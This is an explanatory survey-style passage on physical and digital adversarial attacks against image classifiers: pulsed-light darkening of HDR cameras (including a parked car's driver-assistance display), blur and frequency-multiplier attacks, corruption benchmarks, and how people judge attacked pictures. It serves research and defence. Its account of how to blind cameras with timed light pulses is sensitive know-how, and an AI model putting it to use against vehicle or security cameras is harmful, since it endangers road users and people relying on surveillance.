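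This attack uses no feedback from a classifier, and the researchers measured the brightness and contrast of the cameras' output, not classification errors. They compared seven cameras under the pulses, steady light of matched brightness, and randomly timed flashes. The table gives the share of frames at least 80% darker than in the comparison recording.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
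|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These figures exaggerate the darkening, because the comparison recordings had a lamp shining into the lens. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. The scene with no added light was therefore 84% darker than the one under steady light, and would itself have counted as extreme darkening. The pulses still had an effect, since a lamp pointed at a camera should not make the picture darker than it is with no lamp. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with pulses, and in none of the twenty with steady or random light.

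The effect also occurs to some extent without HDR. On the camera without HDR, 27.0% of frames were at least 50% darker in one comparison and 30.3% in the other. Three cameras showed no extreme darkening. Images from two of them were mostly brighter than under steady light, and images from the third lost contrast in some areas.

Surrounding light weakened the attack considerably. In simulated daylight, the output changed by less than about 8% even at the closest range. On two real cameras, the effect shrank with distance, lamp angle and room lighting.

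Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot software. Its display normally showed a green path when the way was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. Under the pulses, it showed neither. In 23.0% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the lamp, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. The researchers compared these results only with the lamp switched off, so ordinary dazzle could explain part of the effect. They also could not observe what OpenPilot detected internally.

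Their proposed defence compares the exposures with one another and discards any that don't fit before merging. In 756 simulated night scenes with three exposures each, the check found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median error in brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, the test corrupted only the longest exposure, and a sudden harmless change of light could also trigger the check. Cameras that record all their exposures at the same moment should be much less vulnerable, because the attack depends on a time gap between exposures.

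## Blur as an attack

Blur mixes light between neighbouring pixels but keeps the total the same, whereas lighting attacks change how much light each part of a picture shows. An attacker can blur a picture by editing the image file or by moving the camera during the exposure. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also mentions attaching an optical film. How well the attack works depends mostly on how freely the attacker can choose the blur.

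### What different kernels remove

The weights that blur uses to average a pixel with its neighbours form a table called the kernel. With k for the weights,

$$x'_p=\sum_q k_q\,x_{p+q},\qquad \sum_q k_q=1.$$

Because the weights in a blur kernel add up to 1, blurring leaves an area of uniform brightness unchanged. A camera's blur kernel is the image it takes of a single point of light, called the point spread function in optics.

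In a Gaussian kernel, the weights decrease with distance from the center, following a bell curve of width σ. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point over a disk, so the usual defocus kernel has equal weights inside a circle of radius R. If the camera moves steadily during the exposure, each point leaves a streak, so the motion-blur kernel has equal weights along a line of N pixels.

Blurring multiplies the height of each wave in the picture by a factor that depends on the kernel. For a wave with f cycles per pixel, the factors are

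$$\text{Gaussian: } e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2},\qquad \text{defocus: } \frac{2J_1(2\pi Rf)}{2\pi Rf},\qquad \text{motion: } \frac{\sin(\pi Nf)}{N\sin(\pi f)},$$

where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, which oscillates like a sine wave that slowly dies away. The size of the factor at each frequency is the modulation transfer function, a standard measure of lens sharpness. The Gaussian factor shrinks steadily and never quite reaches zero. The defocus factor reaches zero at f = 0.61/R and the motion factor at f = 1/N. Just beyond those points they are negative, so faint stripes reappear with light and dark swapped. Motion blur also leaves stripes parallel to the movement untouched.

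The row below crosses from a dark striped area to a light striped one, and the stripes continue past both ends.

| Row | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.425, 0.675, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Three equal weights | 0.33, 0.27, 0.33, 0.43, 0.67, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77 |

The bell-shaped weights erase the stripes completely. The edge between the two areas still goes from 0.3 to 0.8, but less steeply. Three equal weights, a short motion blur, leave a third of the stripes' contrast and reverse it, so the first pixel, which was darker than the second, is now lighter.

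Real lenses produce more complicated kernels, which vary with colour and position in the picture. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, computed kernels for lens faults such as astigmatism and coma, matched them in size to disks, and tested 70 networks. The networks' ranking changed with the kernel. Astigmatism at the highest strength lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by almost 65 percentage points, and that of a version trained on heavily altered pictures by 52. Müller and colleagues conclude that a network's accuracy on disk blur is a weak guide to its accuracy on real lens blur, though they add that lenses rarely blur a whole picture as much as the strongest kernels in the study do.

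### Blur that nobody chose

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how classifiers cope with such changes when nobody is attacking. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. Four are blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. Brightness and contrast are also on the list. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, they divided a network's errors E by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

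$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Here c is the corruption and s is the severity. Averaging over all 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE). The table lists ResNet-50's scores alongside CLIP accuracies from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

| Corruption | ResNet-50, errors relative to AlexNet | CLIP, accuracy |
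|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75% | 24.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 89% | 15.8% |
| Motion blur | 78% | 25.0% |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 26.6% |
| Brightness | 57% | 55.0% |
| Contrast | 71% | 17.6% |
| Mean of all 15 | 76.7% | 25.7% |

Both networks made far fewer errors on images with altered brightness than on images with any type of blur. ResNet-50's error is lower partly because it is more accurate on ordinary photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the accuracy lost to corruption, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, scoring 105% against AlexNet's baseline of 100%.

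The best recent models do much better than ResNet-50, which gets about 60% of the corrupted pictures in ImageNet-C wrong. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C error scores for large image encoders, each with a simple classifier trained on top. DINOv3 scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7, DINOv2 24.1, SigLIP 2 30.0 and EVA-CLIP 33.0. Ordinary accuracy doesn't explain these differences, because the five encoders all score between 87.3% and 89.3% on unaltered photographs. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on those photographs but has a much higher error on the corrupted ones.

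CLIP's accuracies are lower than these, but CLIP chose among label names without a classifier trained on ImageNet, and accuracies this low suggest a test at high severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object, so some errors at that level don't show a weakness in the model.

*VLM-RobustBench* adapts the mCE to vision-language models, using 49 corruptions and a different reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B made 62.9% as many errors as the reference on general questions about pictures. InternVL3.5-14B, the best model on the harder academic questions, made 85.0% as many errors as the reference on those.

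### What counts as a blur attack

The simplest blur attack fixes the kernel's shape and searches for a strength that causes an error. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, used gradients to adjust the width of a Gaussian kernel, separately for each colour channel. On 250 ImageNet pictures from five categories, kernels 9 pixels wide gave error rates of 95.2% for ResNet-50 and 96.1% for DenseNet-121. Kernels 3 pixels wide gave 47.6% and 44.1%.

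The search started at σ = 10, and this first kernel already caused the error in nearly every case, so searching further contributed almost nothing. Such a wide bell curve is almost flat within a 9-by-9 window, where even the corner weights are within 15% of the centre's. The results therefore show the effect of a strong, nearly uniform blur and provide little evidence about tuning it.

Some papers also use "blur" or "soft" for perturbations that merely look smooth, like the low-frequency patches of Guo, Frank and Weinberger. Those patches are added to the photograph without removing its fine detail, and sharpening the picture would not remove them.

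The attacker gains more by choosing the kernel's direction, or by using different kernels in different places. As with uneven lighting, a choice that helps at one pixel can be useless at another. In the four-pixel row from earlier, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 with gradient 3, −1, 1, −3, suppose the attacker may average each pixel equally with its left or right neighbour. Averaging every pixel with its right neighbour gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and raises the loss by about 0.9. Using the left neighbour throughout raises it by the same amount. If the left half of the row uses right neighbours and the right half uses left neighbours, the rise is 1.4, and a free choice at every pixel makes it 1.6.

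An attack that can choose the blur freely at every pixel hardly produces blur any more. Each pixel can take nearly any value between those of its neighbours, so textured parts of the image can look like noise. Only even areas such as clear sky avoid this, because the neighbouring pixels are all alike.

Nan and colleagues used one kernel for the whole picture but let the attack choose its 25 weights. Each weight started at 0.04, which gives a plain 5-by-5 average, and could change by up to 0.025. With full access to an ordinary network, the attack cut accuracy from 96.7% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.1% to 57.4% on German traffic signs. A 5-by-5 average is already a strong blur for pictures 32 pixels wide, and the reported figures don't separate its effect from the effect of adjusting the weights. The stated limit also doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. If they all rose or fell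 together, the kernel could multiply the brightness of a uniform area by anything from 0.375 to 1.625, which would make this partly a brightness attack.

### Moving the object and the background

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, gave separate kernels to just two regions, so that the result would look like real motion. Their attack first uses another network to separate the main object from the background. It then makes a series of copies of the picture in which each region has moved a little further along its own straight path, and blends them:

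$$x'_p=\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_{p,i}\left(O^{(i)}_p+B^{(i)}_p\right).$$

$O^{(i)}$ and $B^{(i)}$ are the object and the background after i of N small steps. All the object's pixels share one set of weights k, and all the background's pixels share another. The attacker starts from the sharp picture and adjusts the weights and both movements over ten gradient steps. In the main tests, each region could move by up to 40% of the picture's size, and the blend could include up to 15 copies, with the largest weight on the unmoved copy.

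Guo and colleagues prepared the attacks on Inception-v3, using ImageNet-style photographs from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. The defences in the last two columns are the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and the winning denoiser. Sharma and colleagues had attacked both with low-frequency noise.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
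| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 22.7% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Defocus blur | 30.0% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| One motion for the whole picture | 62.4% | 29.8% | 38.9% | 28.4% |
| Separate motions | 65.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% | 31.0% |
| Separate kernel for every pixel | 89.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| Momentum-based noise | 97.8% | 47.1% | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Best transferable noise (TIDIM) | 98.5% | 75.2% | 37.4% | 38.3% |

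Motion blur was weaker than noise against undefended networks, but much stronger than ordinary momentum-based noise against the defences. TIDIM, a kind of noise designed to transfer between networks, did about as well as motion blur against the defences. Using a separate blur kernel for each pixel beat both, but Guo and colleagues concede that the resulting pictures look unnatural and rather noisy.

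Separating the object from the background added only about three points on Inception-v3. According to the formula, it can also create artefacts, because cutting out the object leaves a hole in the background. If the two regions move differently, some copies will have dark gaps or overly bright overlaps.

The weights matter much more. In a separate comparison where the attacker always chose the movements, the attack succeeded on 65.3% of pictures with tuned weights but only 36.4% with equal ones. A camera that moves steadily with its shutter open gives every moment equal weight, while tuned weights would need something like an object that jumps and pauses. The 36.4% is therefore the better estimate for ordinary motion blur. It is close to the 34.7% for Gaussian blur, although the strengths of the two blurs are hard to compare.

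The direction of movement may also matter little. Success peaked at around 45 degrees, but Guo and colleagues attribute this to their limit, which applies to horizontal and vertical movement separately and so allows the longest streaks along the diagonal.

To test the attack with a moving camera, the researchers used equal weights and a single movement for the whole scene. In a simulated neighbourhood with 70 cars, they computed a harmful movement for each view, moved the virtual camera accordingly and averaged the frames. The resulting pictures fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time, but fooled three other networks only 9.7% to 14.6% of the time. The computed versions had fooled those three 82.9% to 90.2% of the time, so most of the transfer must have come from something in the computed pictures that the moving camera didn't reproduce.

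They also photographed a cup with a phone, then took a longer exposure while moving the phone in the computed direction. Inception-v3 misclassified the blurred photograph, and they give four more examples. They adjusted the distance of the movement by trial and error, so the photographs show that real motion blur can cause misclassification, but not how often a planned movement would succeed or whether a random one would work as well.

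Deblurring software can undo some of the damage. DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens blurred photographs, reduced the tuned attack's success rate from 65.3% to 31.4%, and to 22.9% after further training on pictures produced by the attack. Nan and colleagues instead search for a sharp picture and a kernel that together reproduce the blurred input, using an image generator to favour plausible sharp pictures. Against their own 25-weight attack, this raised accuracy to 66.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on traffic signs, provided the defender knew the attack was a blur. The attacker had full access to the defence, but finding useful gradients through its 500 cleaning steps is difficult, so a better attack might lower these figures.

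### MUFIA, one multiplier for each frequency

The Multiplicative Filter Attack (MUFIA) covers blur, contrast and brightness with a single operation. Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, split the picture's brightness channel into square blocks, take the DCT of each, and multiply every coefficient by a number that depends only on its frequency. The colour channels stay as they were. Multipliers of 1 leave the picture unchanged. On the four-pixel row, the familiar changes correspond to these multipliers:

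| Change | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast halved about the mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrast halved about zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The attacker uses gradients to find the table of multipliers Q that minimises

$$\max\big(\cos(f(\hat x),c)+\kappa,\,0\big)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(D(\hat x),D(x))\big).$$

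Here f(x̂) is the network's scores for the altered picture, c is a list with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and D is the DCT. The first term pushes the scores away from the correct label, and the second keeps the altered picture's DCT coefficients similar to the original's. Machiraju and colleagues set κ to 0.99 and λ to 20 and ran 100 steps.

The similarity term can miss large changes in brightness, because cosine similarity compares the proportions within two lists and ignores their overall size. Multiplying every coefficient of a grey picture by 0.1 would leave it nearly black without incurring a penalty. With κ at 0.99, the first term also makes the search continue long after the label has changed.

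The table includes networks trained specifically to resist common corruptions. AugMix and PRIME train networks on randomly altered pictures, and CARD combines several pruned networks. DeiT-B is a vision transformer that led the ImageNet-C ranking at the time.

| Dataset and model | Unaltered | Common corruptions | MUFIA | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 73.5% | 0% | 0.076 |
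| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 95.8% | 89.1% | 0% | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-10, CARD | 96.6% | 92.8% | 38.7% | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.196 |
| ImageNet, AugMix | 77.3% | 49.3% | 0.4% | 0.243 |
| ImageNet, PRIME | 75.3% | 56.4% | 0.5% | 0.224 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | 81.4% | 67.6% | 6.7% | 0.221 |

AugMix and PRIME considerably improved accuracy on common corruptions but made no difference against MUFIA on ImageNet. Machiraju and colleagues conclude that such training does not carry over to new combinations of blur and brightness. The ImageNet attacks changed the pictures more than a typical common corruption does, since their LPIPS distances were above the common-corruption average of about 0.13. Machiraju and colleagues consider the changes modest because the distances are within the range for common corruptions, which goes up to about 0.45.

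It is also doubtful that much of this is blur or lighting. On CIFAR-10 the block is as large as the picture, so the attacker has 1,024 multipliers for 1,024 brightness values. Unless some coefficients are zero, suitable multipliers can turn any picture into any other, and only the similarity term prevents this. The ImageNet attack is a fairer test because all 56-by-56 blocks share the same 3,136 multipliers. Even there, the pictures that fooled DeiT-B looked grainy rather than blurred. Sharing multipliers also prevents the attack from blurring an object and its background differently.

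### From average to worst case

ImageNet-C averages over a fixed list of changes, while an attacker picks the worst one for each picture. How much that lowers accuracy depends on whether the errors overlap. Suppose a network is 90% accurate under each of ten blurs, so its average accuracy is also 90%. If every blur causes errors on the same pictures, accuracy under attack is still 90%. If each blur causes errors on a different tenth of the pictures, the attacker can find a blur that works for every picture, and accuracy falls to zero.

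DeiT-B's drop from 67.6% to 6.7% reflects both this effect and MUFIA's ability to make changes that are not on ImageNet-C's list. Counting the pictures that the network classifies correctly under all 75 versions would help to separate the two. Much of the drop probably comes from the number of values the attacker can adjust. When Hsiung and colleagues searched over a single brightness value, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 69% accuracy, close to its average under preset brightness changes, though the ranges differed. MUFIA adjusts 3,136 multipliers and left the same type of network with less than 1% accuracy.

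## What people accept: unnoticeable, recognisable or natural-looking

An altered picture can meet three different standards. It is unnoticeable if a viewer comparing it with the original cannot see a difference, recognisable if viewers still label it correctly, and natural-looking if someone who sees only the altered version does not suspect a change. Researchers often call all three "imperceptibility" and report one similarity score for them. This matters little for very faint noise, which usually meets all three standards, but changes in lighting and blur often meet one and fail another.

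An unnoticeable change leaves a picture as recognisable and natural-looking as the original. A picture can also be recognisable without looking natural, such as a photographic negative of a stop sign. A seamless edit that turns a dog into a cat looks natural, but the dog is no longer recognisable and "cat" is now the right answer. By definition, an adversarial example only has to be recognisable. An attacker who wants to avoid attention must also meet one of the other standards, depending on the viewer. Looking natural is enough to get past a moderator checking uploads, who has no original to compare. A photographer looking at a copy of her own picture does have the original, so the change has to be unnoticeable.

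| Altered picture | Unnoticeable | Recognisable | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon street, relit as dusk | No | Yes | Usually |
| Dog under heavy blur | No | Depends on the blur and the label | As a bad photograph |
| Clear sky with soft blotches | Rarely | Yes | No |

The dusk picture is obviously different beside the original. Alone, it looks natural if its details are consistent, but short noon shadows under an orange sky would show that it was edited. If the classifier labels the time of day, the edit also changes the correct label.

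Whether people still recognise the blurred dog depends largely on how specific the label is. Viewers may still see that it is a dog when the blur is too strong for them to tell the breed, and ImageNet has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds. Whether the blur arouses suspicion depends on the setting, since blur is normal in a frame filmed from a moving car but odd in a passport photograph.

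The blotches may change each pixel far less than the dusk version does, yet they look worse because a clear sky has no detail to hide them. The same blotches on gravel might meet all three standards. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) uses this masking in an attack that makes neighbouring pixels of similar colour change by similar amounts. The attack therefore gives a sky a nearly even tint but can add noise to gravel.

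Against Inception-v3, this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and the ordinary one both succeeded on 99% of pictures, with perturbations averaging 3.00 and 4.91 in L2 length. Plain PGD's perturbations were the shortest, averaging 1.80, but Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues argue that this does not make them the least visible. They support this by magnifying single pictures, subtracting the local average at each pixel and dividing by a measure of the local variation. In their example, this exposed the patterns left by ordinary attacks without the original for comparison, while the smoothed perturbation stayed invisible. They judged visibility from examples and did not test it on viewers.

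### Should an attack avoid low frequencies?

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, argue that an attack should leave low frequencies alone because people notice changes there. Their attack, SSAH, pushes the network's internal features for the altered picture x′ away from those of the original x and towards those of the least similar picture in the same batch. A penalty discourages low-frequency changes:

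$$\min_{x'}\;\lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1+\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}(x,x').$$

The function φ keeps only the coarse part of a wavelet transform. With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues use, it replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. In a single row, the blocks become pairs, so the four pixels from earlier (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8) have averages of 0.4 and 0.6. Noise that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 leaves both averages unchanged and incurs no penalty. A brightness shift of 0.05 changes each pixel by just as much but moves both averages, so it incurs the full penalty.

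On ImageNet, the penalty cut the attack's low-frequency change from 1.05 to 0.06 and lowered its success rate only from 98.56% to 98.01%. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the pictures less overall than SSAH did (1.51 versus 1.81), but its low-frequency change was 0.67. As in the earlier white-box tests, an attacker with full access to an undefended network has little need to change low frequencies.

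Huang and colleagues' lightness attack alters exactly what SSAH protects, on the grounds that people accept changes in lighting. The two positions are compatible because SSAH is meant to be unnoticeable, while the lightness attack is meant only to look natural, so a viewer may notice that the lighting has changed without finding it odd.

Both premises are too broad. According to the contrast sensitivity measurements described earlier, people best see stripes about 3 to 6 pixels wide when a 224-pixel-wide picture spans 10 degrees of visual angle. Averaging over two pixels largely preserves these stripes, so SSAH protects them along with the slowest gradients. That leaves the attack to change the finest detail, which people see poorly. Its perturbations may well be hard to notice, but this doesn't show that people readily notice slow changes. A gradual change from light to dark is harder to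 see than stripes a few pixels wide.

Luo and colleagues have better support for their further claim that people notice changes in smooth areas more than at edges and in textures. This agrees with contrast masking, and in their example pictures SSAH's changes gathered around edges and textures. However, their main evidence comes from computed measures. Low-frequency change fell, as expected, because the attack penalises it directly. They also use FID, which compares two sets of pictures by their Inception-v3 features, and the penalty lowered it only from 4.63 to 3.90.

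The lightness premise is plausible for ordinary exposure changes, since people are used to seeing the same street at noon and at dusk, but it does not cover every smooth change or tone curve. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues' least constrained curves produced overexposed areas, and their NIQE scores are poor evidence of naturalness.

An unnoticeable attack also meets the other two standards, but adversarial training makes networks more resistant to it. SSAH lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, only from 84.9% to about 78.7%. A real lamp also cannot produce changes that cancel within every block of four pixels. An attacker facing either limit has more reason to use a visible change that looks natural.

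### What people recognise under low contrast and blur

Recognisability is the easiest of the three standards to test, because there is a correct answer. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. Viewers then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Each of twelve experiments had three to six participants, who usually completed 1,280 trials each. The researchers compared their answers with those of three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet.

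In one experiment, the researchers scaled the contrast of greyscale pictures around mid-grey, to between 100% and 1% of the original. In another, they blurred pictures using Gaussian kernels with widths of up to 40 pixels. People were more accurate than the networks in both, by a small margin at low contrast and a larger one under blur. Many blurred pictures that the networks got wrong were still recognisable to people, which supports using blur as an attack on networks of that generation.

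Contrast can be reduced so far that people can't name the object either, and a classifier's error on such a picture is not an adversarial example. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, an earlier report from 2017 on some of these experiments, gives accuracies of about 91% to 94% for people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet at full contrast. At 1% contrast, where the whole picture uses about three of the 256 brightness levels, people scored 6.25%, which is chance, while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right.

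The test also does not cover the dusk scene. Geirhos and colleagues left out unusually bright and dark photographs, about 5% of them, because viewers' eyes adapt to the average brightness of the screen and such pictures may be harder to recognise. The same dusk photograph could therefore be easier to recognise in a dark room than on a white web page. Shen and colleagues' larger study did include brightness, but its viewers also had only a fifth of a second per picture. People who can look for longer would probably recognise more, so both studies probably understate what an ordinary viewer can recognise.

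Choosing among 16 categories is also much easier than choosing among ImageNet's thousand. If blur changes a network's answer from one breed of terrier to another, that counts as an error on ImageNet, but most viewers might make the same one. A study of 16 categories can't show that viewers would still recognise the breed. It would be fairer to count only errors that cross into another of the broad categories, or to ask viewers to choose between the correct breed and the network's answer.

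Models have since caught up with people on average accuracy. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the same group reports 85,120 trials with 90 participants. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the distorted sets, though people again saw the images only briefly. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues report that a large OpenCLIP model averaged 78% across the 17 sets of the same benchmark, compared with 72% for people. Some older tests no longer separate strong models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that current models level off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, and offers harder distortions.

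A higher average does not mean that the model gets every picture right that a person does. To compare errors, Wolff and colleagues use error consistency, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for their accuracies and $c$ for the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong,

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}},\qquad c_{\text{chance}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

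Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree in this sense on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. κ was 0.28 between the OpenCLIP model and people, and 0.43 between one person and another.

These figures allow an estimate of how often a model fails on a distorted picture that a person recognises. With accuracies of 78% for the model and 72% for people, and a κ of 0.28, the person would be right and the model wrong on about 11% of pictures, and the reverse would hold on about 17%. The estimate is rough because the published values are averages over many conditions. Still, it suggests that a model can be more accurate than people overall and yet fail on a good number of distorted pictures that people recognise, even before an attacker searches for the worst distortion.

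Blurring every picture slightly before the model saw it raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37. Wolff and colleagues attribute the increase to human vision, which passes mainly low frequencies when a picture appears briefly. A fixed mild blur can therefore make a large model's errors coincide more with people's, which is of little use to an attacker. But an attacker who chooses a separate blur for each picture could still find errors that people avoid.

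### When there is no original picture

Some attacks give up the original altogether. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, generate new pictures of a subject, for example one particular corgi, in other poses and places. They start from a few photographs of the dog, fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on them, and have GPT-4o write prompts for more varied scenes. The attack then draws pictures from

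$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{vic}}(x\mid y_{\text{target}})\;p_{\text{dis}}(x\mid \text{concept}).$$

The first factor is large when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the second is large when the picture shows the right dog. If the second factor allowed only small variations on one photograph, few pictures would make both factors large. Allowing any pose and background gives the attacker many more candidates.

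A picture generated from a concept has no single original to compare it with, so neither "unnoticeable" nor an LPIPS distance applies. It has to be recognisable as the concept the attacker chose. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues say that a concept can be a single object, an individual animal or a whole class such as "corgi". A generated dog with different markings would be acceptable if the task is to name the breed, but not if it is to identify one particular corgi.

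When the classifier gives the target label a very high probability, the picture may have started to look like the wrong class. One of the researchers' two selection rules guards against this. Among pictures for which the classifier ranks the target label equally high, it keeps the one with the lowest probability for that label. This is sensible, but it relies on the network under attack. Only viewers can establish that the dog is still the same dog, and the question to ask them is who or what the picture shows, not whether it looks altered.

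### What viewers notice in attacked pictures

Participants in Sharif, Bauer and Reiter's experiment, described earlier, labelled pictures, so its results don't show which perturbations a viewer would notice. The experiment is nevertheless often taken as evidence about noticing, and both Luo and colleagues and Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues cite it when they discuss imperceptibility. It is strong evidence only that L-infinity distance does not predict recognition. SSIM did separate the two sets of pictures, but the researchers had used SSIM to make them differ, so the result is little evidence about smaller differences in SSIM.

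To test whether attacked pictures look natural, Shaar and colleagues showed eight people one picture at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. They used 50 untouched pictures and 50 from each of four attacks. The last column gives each attack's average success on eight other networks when it was prepared on ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Judged original | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
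| Untouched | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 45.9% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 46.2% |
| Latent attack | 19.0% | 88.7% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 81.3% |

DiffAttack's 57.0% is better compared with the result for untouched pictures than with the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the level of chance. The 50% makes the attack look successful, but viewers called 43% of DiffAttack's pictures modified and only 8.5% of the untouched ones, so they could often tell the difference. If half the pictures were untouched and half came from DiffAttack, the same answers would be correct about 67% of the time, and for the latent attack the figure would be about 86%.

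The latent attack's perturbations were the smoothest of those compared, but viewers caught them as often as those of GI-FGSM, which works directly on pixels. Smoothness alone evidently does not make a picture look natural. The study can't show whether smoothness helps, because the perturbations also differed in size. The latent attack did transfer far better than GI-FGSM at about the same level of suspicion, and it transferred better than P2FA while raising less suspicion.

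The study had only eight viewers, and Shaar and colleagues call the result a directional signal. If everyone judged every picture, the gap between 19.2% and 19.0% is a single answer out of 400. Four out of five pictures were modified, and the viewers knew that some were, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through ordinary photographs. They had no originals to compare and did not name the objects, so the study did not test the other two standards. Four attacks were also too few to establish whether LPIPS or SSIM predicts what people notice.

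### How to compare attacks fairly

Most attack papers don't test their images on human viewers and report only one success rate and one average similarity score. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), for example, blends the outputs of ten standard attacks, with weights chosen to fool the network while keeping SSIM high. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, its reported success rate is 99.77% with an average SSIM of 0.944, compared with 79.14% and 0.832 for another attack, AdvAD. However, DASH optimised SSIM and AdvAD may not have. LPIPS and FID, on which DASH also reports improvements, are fairer tests because DASH did not optimise them in these experiments.

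A second problem is that researchers usually average the distortion over successful attacks only, so the averages for two attacks can cover different sets of pictures. Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 pictures. Attack A fools the network on 60 of them, each with an LPIPS of 0.05. Attack B fools it on the same 60, each with an LPIPS of 0.04, and on 30 harder pictures, each with an LPIPS of 0.20.

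| | Success | Average LPIPS | Success within 0.04 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 0.050 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 90% | 0.093 | 60% | 60% | 90% |

By its average, B looks almost twice as conspicuous as A. In fact it changed every picture that A fooled by less, and its average is higher only because it also succeeded on difficult pictures. The last three columns avoid the mistake. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues draw the full curve that such columns sample:

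$$P(D)=\frac{\text{pictures fooled with distortion at most } D}{\text{pictures labelled correctly before the attack}}.$$

Every attack's success rate is calculated over the same number of pictures, and a picture on which the attack fails counts as a failure at any distortion D. Some attacks search for the smallest successful change to each picture, while others use a strength fixed in advance. To put both kinds on one curve, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues run the fixed-strength attacks at several strengths and keep the smallest successful change to each picture. They measured distortion by L2, but the method works with LPIPS or any other distance.

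A single pair of success and LPIPS scores can also reflect an arbitrary choice of settings. Shaar and colleagues found that more search steps raised both the latent attack's success rate and its LPIPS. Removing the blurring step raised average success from 89.9% to 98.2% and LPIPS from 0.235 to 0.381. The latent attack can therefore look better or worse than a rival depending on which version the researcher picks.

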